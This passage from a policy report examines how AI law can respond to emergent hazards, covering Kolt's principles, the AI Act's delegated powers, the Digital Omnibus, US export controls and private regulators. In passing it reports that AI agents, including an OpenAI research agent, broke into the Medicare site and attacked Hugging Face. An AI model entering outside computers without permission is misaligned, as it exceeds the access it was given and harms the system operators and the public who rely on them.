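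The legal scholar Kolt applied the dilemma to AI in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt expected widely used AI to cause such events, and he found three gaps in the US and EU proposals of the time, which later laws have closed unevenly.

| Gap | What Kolt found | The position now |
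|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems | The main US proposals ignored them, and an EU draft exempted any provider whose instructions ruled out high-risk uses | Mostly closed for the largest models, by the AI Act and three state laws |
| Proliferation and misuse | The proposals hardly mentioned misuse | Partly closed: large developers must assess risks such as help with weapons, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public |
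| Damage to social and political institutions | The proposals concentrated on harm to individuals | Mostly open: EU providers can drop a risk that weaker models share, and the state laws count only single catastrophes |

Kolt proposes five principles: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and "recalibrating risk". To anticipate large-scale harm, regulators would measure what the best systems can do, make developers disclose their audits, and protect or even pay whistleblowers.

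Diversification means using several safeguards that don't fail for the same reason. If three independent safeguards each miss a hazard 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always fail together, all three miss it 20% of the time. Testing, monitoring and incident reporting are not very independent when the same developer does all three, so Kolt would also place duties on chip makers and cloud companies, and have more than one regulator.

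Any law that relies on human oversight is hard to scale. If a system makes a million decisions a day and a person needs one minute to check each, checking them all takes more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. Kolt would invest in automated auditing instead. He admits that some of these methods will fail or backfire, which is one reason for his fourth principle, experimentation. A regulator might pay the public to find flaws in risky systems, offer randomly chosen groups different rewards, and plant some flaws to see whether anybody reports them.

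The last principle gives extra weight to worst cases. Kolt draws on the "maximin" rule, which tells a government to choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Suppose that having no rules for a new kind of agent brings society a benefit of 10 if the agents are safe and a loss of 100 if they are dangerous, while strict rules bring a benefit of 4 or a loss of 20. Maximin favours strict rules. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours them only if the chance *p* that the agents are dangerous is high enough:

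4 − 24p > 10 − 110p, so p > 0.07

Maximin's result depends on which worst cases are listed. If strict rules might also delay a system that would have helped stop a pandemic, their worst outcome could be −150, and maximin would favour no rules. Kolt accepts that neither action nor inaction is safe by default.

### Powers to change the scope

The EU can update parts of the AI Act without passing a new law. For some changes, the European Commission can adopt a "delegated act", which alters specified details of a law under a power granted by the legislators. The table lists the main routes.

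| Provision | What can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7(1) | The Commission can add or modify a high-risk use | The use falls within one of eight listed areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equals that of uses already listed |
| Article 7(3) | The Commission can remove a high-risk use | The use no longer poses a significant risk, and removal doesn't lower overall protection |
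| Article 51(3) | The Commission can change the compute threshold for systemic risk | The change is needed to keep up with the state of the art, for example after gains in efficiency |
| Article 52(4) | The Commission can update the criteria for designating models below the threshold | None beyond the general procedure |
| Article 5 | Only legislators can add a banned practice | A full legislative amendment |

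Article 97, which the European Parliament and Council revised in 2026, sets out the general procedure for delegated acts. Either institution can block an act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. If the Commission took six months to draft an act adding a high-risk use, a year could pass before that use was on the list.

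Article 7, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* page, also lists what the European Commission must consider, such as how far people depend on the system's output and whether the harm is reversible. The Commission doesn't have to wait for proven harm, because "documented allegations" can be enough to show significant concern. But in its first yearly review of the lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission interprets the test as requiring a "demonstrable and comparable risk", which is a demanding standard for a hazard that has only just appeared.

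Article 7 is also badly suited to emergent hazards because it depends on what a system is intended for. Nobody intended OpenAI's research agent to break into the Medicare site. A companion chatbot has a clear purpose, but companionship isn't one of the eight areas, which include employment, education and law enforcement. So the Commission couldn't add companion chatbots to the list even with excellent evidence that they made people lonelier.

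One member state proposed considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The European Commission thought other EU law seemed to cover the risk, and marked the issue for monitoring. Such a ban would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had built them for other purposes.

Scheduled reviews may eventually lead to wider changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must assess the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. It must also consider new areas by August 2028 and review the whole Act by August 2029, then repeat both every four years. But a review only produces a report, and legislators must still agree to any new area. California's Department of Technology also reviews the state's definition of a frontier model but can only recommend changes.

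A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless legislators renew it, which forces them to make a decision. The Commission's powers last for five years at a time, but they don't force a decision because they renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Colorado's law on automated decisions has a real sunset clause. The law gives organisations 60 days to fix violations, but this period will no longer be available after 2029. Sunset clauses help remove outdated rules, but they can also end a protection through deadlock. Several US surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 because the two houses of Congress had not agreed on a renewal.

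### What Cambridge researchers asked for in 2021

Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) saw the limits of Article 7 in the first draft. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, they asked that the Commission be able to add both uses outside the eight areas and uses that pose a substantial risk of societal harm. Their example was a digital assistant that promotes certain products or ideologies, which could shift markets and elections even if its effect on any one user was negligible.

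The legislators adopted neither request. Article 7 still requires a system to fall within one of the eight areas and still covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission must consider whether harm could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group, which helps address discrimination. It must also weigh a system's benefits to "society at large", but the text does not list harm to society as a corresponding factor.

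Clarke and colleagues had more success with two other recommendations. They asked for fixed dates for revisions, which Article 112 provides. They also urged the Commission to work out how to regulate general-purpose systems before these dominated the market, and the final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, so societal harm is a ground for regulating the most capable models, though it is not a ground for adding an ordinary system to the high-risk list.

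### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards explaining how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of them. Many countries were also late in setting up their supervisory authorities.

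The Commission therefore proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the duties for uses such as hiring and benefits by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

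Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only gave the EU more time. She considers the duties on high-risk systems excessive. People who think the duties are necessary have as much reason to complain, because the duties will now first apply more than six and a half years after the first draft.

A high-risk system already in use before the new date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, so a lender could keep an old credit model indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus also seems to have postponed the Commission's power to update the list, because Article 7 belongs to the part of the Act that now applies from December 2027. The Commission was given this power for an initial five years from August 2024, so it would have only 20 months left to use it.

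The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates and became enforceable in August 2026. Until December 2027, the EU therefore has something close to the narrow law that supporters of the proposal want. It places enforceable duties on the developers of advanced models and very few on software that scores benefit claimants, although some bans and transparency rules apply more widely.

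The same package shows that legislators can sometimes move quickly. When the Commission consulted member states in May 2025, most of those present saw no need for new bans. Around the turn of 2026, Grok produced a flood of non-consensual sexualised images. Lawmakers then used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that make such images or child sexual abuse material, including general tools without reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. Lawmakers could act this fast partly because a suitable bill was already before Parliament and the harm was obvious to anyone who saw the images, but neither may be true of an emergent hazard.

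### Export controls used as a brake

The US government acted far faster in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, an older power over what may leave the country, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

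This happened without a legislature having to define an advanced system or foresee a particular hazard. The drawback is that other developers had no settled criteria for judging whether their own models might be next. Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic's models met the government's test on 12 June or what had changed by 1 July. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still withholding the details.

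### Legal certainty and democratic control

Broad powers of this kind invite two objections, and both apply to the June action. Companies can't plan for a rule that officials may create next month, and voters can't hold anyone to account for a decision whose reasons are secret. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts such decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and from much ordinary court review. A government could use the same power against a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove that motive.

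The objections are weaker against the Commission's delegated powers, which are subject to published criteria, a veto and review by the courts. EU treaties allow the Commission to use these powers to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and adding a whole new area to the high-risk list is arguably an essential change. This is a respectable reason for rejecting part of what the Cambridge researchers wanted, but it also means that adding a hazard in an unlisted area requires new legislation, however serious the hazard is.

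Temporary orders could fill part of this gap. Under Article 66 of the EU's data-protection regulation, a national authority can take urgent measures that last no more than three months. An AI regulator could have a similar power to halt a system for 90 days, provided it published its reasons and a court could review them promptly. Legislators would then decide whether to make the restriction permanent. An expiry date is valuable because officials acting on thin evidence will sometimes be wrong. Temporary orders would suit a sudden hazard like the Hugging Face break-in much better than a gradual one like growing loneliness, which nobody could confirm or rule out in 90 days.

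### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would have legislators set the outcomes they want and leave the methods to private companies. The government would license several private regulators, and each AI developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper or better ways of meeting the public targets, while the government checked their results and withdrew the licences of those that failed. Kolt favours the idea as a way to diversify regulators. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would regulate.)

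A private regulator could change its tests within days of a new incident, without waiting for a delegated act. A target such as "agents do not enter outside computers without permission" would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, however the agents got in. But someone must still choose the targets, and they can't set one for a kind of harm that no one has imagined.

Because disasters are rare, the government would also struggle to judge private regulators by their results. Suppose developers under a lax regulator have a 2% chance of a disaster each year, compared with 0.5% under a strict one. After five years, the lax regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record and the strict one about 98%. Developers, meanwhile, would have every reason to choose whichever regulator was cheaper. Credit-rating agencies, paid by the sellers of the securities they rated, gave top ratings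 to many mortgage investments that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The government would therefore have to inspect the private regulators' methods as well as their results, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to supply.

In 2025 California considered a looser version, SB 813, which would have let private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", designated by the state, certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and, in the bill's early form, would have provided a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. It was poorly suited to emergent hazards, because a certifier can check only for dangers it knows about, while the defence could also have applied when a model hurt someone in a way nobody had foreseen. The injured person would then have borne the cost. Lawsuits are slow, but they are among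 the few legal tools that don't require hazards to be listed in advance.

### Making society harder to damage

Governments can also prepare the things that AI might damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems people build and share becomes harder as more developers gain the same abilities. It recommends adapting as well, by finding ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage.

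This approach needs no definition of AI. A repair to the Medicare website would have kept out an intruder, whether it was an AI agent, a simple script or a teenager. The circuit breakers that US regulators introduced after the flash crash pause trading when prices fall sharply, whatever the cause. If Australia had suspended collection of every disputed Robodebt until an official had checked the person's fortnightly wages, far fewer people would have paid money they didn't owe. Measures like these can also limit the damage from hazards that appear later, as long as it takes a familiar form.

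In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, institutions will have some time to adapt. The case for relying on resilience is weaker if agents spread faster than hospitals and small firms can secure their systems.

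Resilience can also shift costs from developers to the public. When a developer's agent breaks into a public website, the public agency pays for the repair unless the law makes the developer contribute. Some harms, such as deaths from an engineered disease, can't be remedied. Resilience also depends on working institutions, which Kulveit and his colleagues fear AI could gradually weaken. Bernardi and his colleagues therefore present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI.

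Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can still change after discovering a mistake. A welfare agency could follow this advice by keeping enough trained staff to assess claims by hand. The extra staff would look wasteful in most years, but they would allow the agency to switch off a faulty program as soon as someone found the fault, whether the program was a ten-line scoring rule or an advanced agent.
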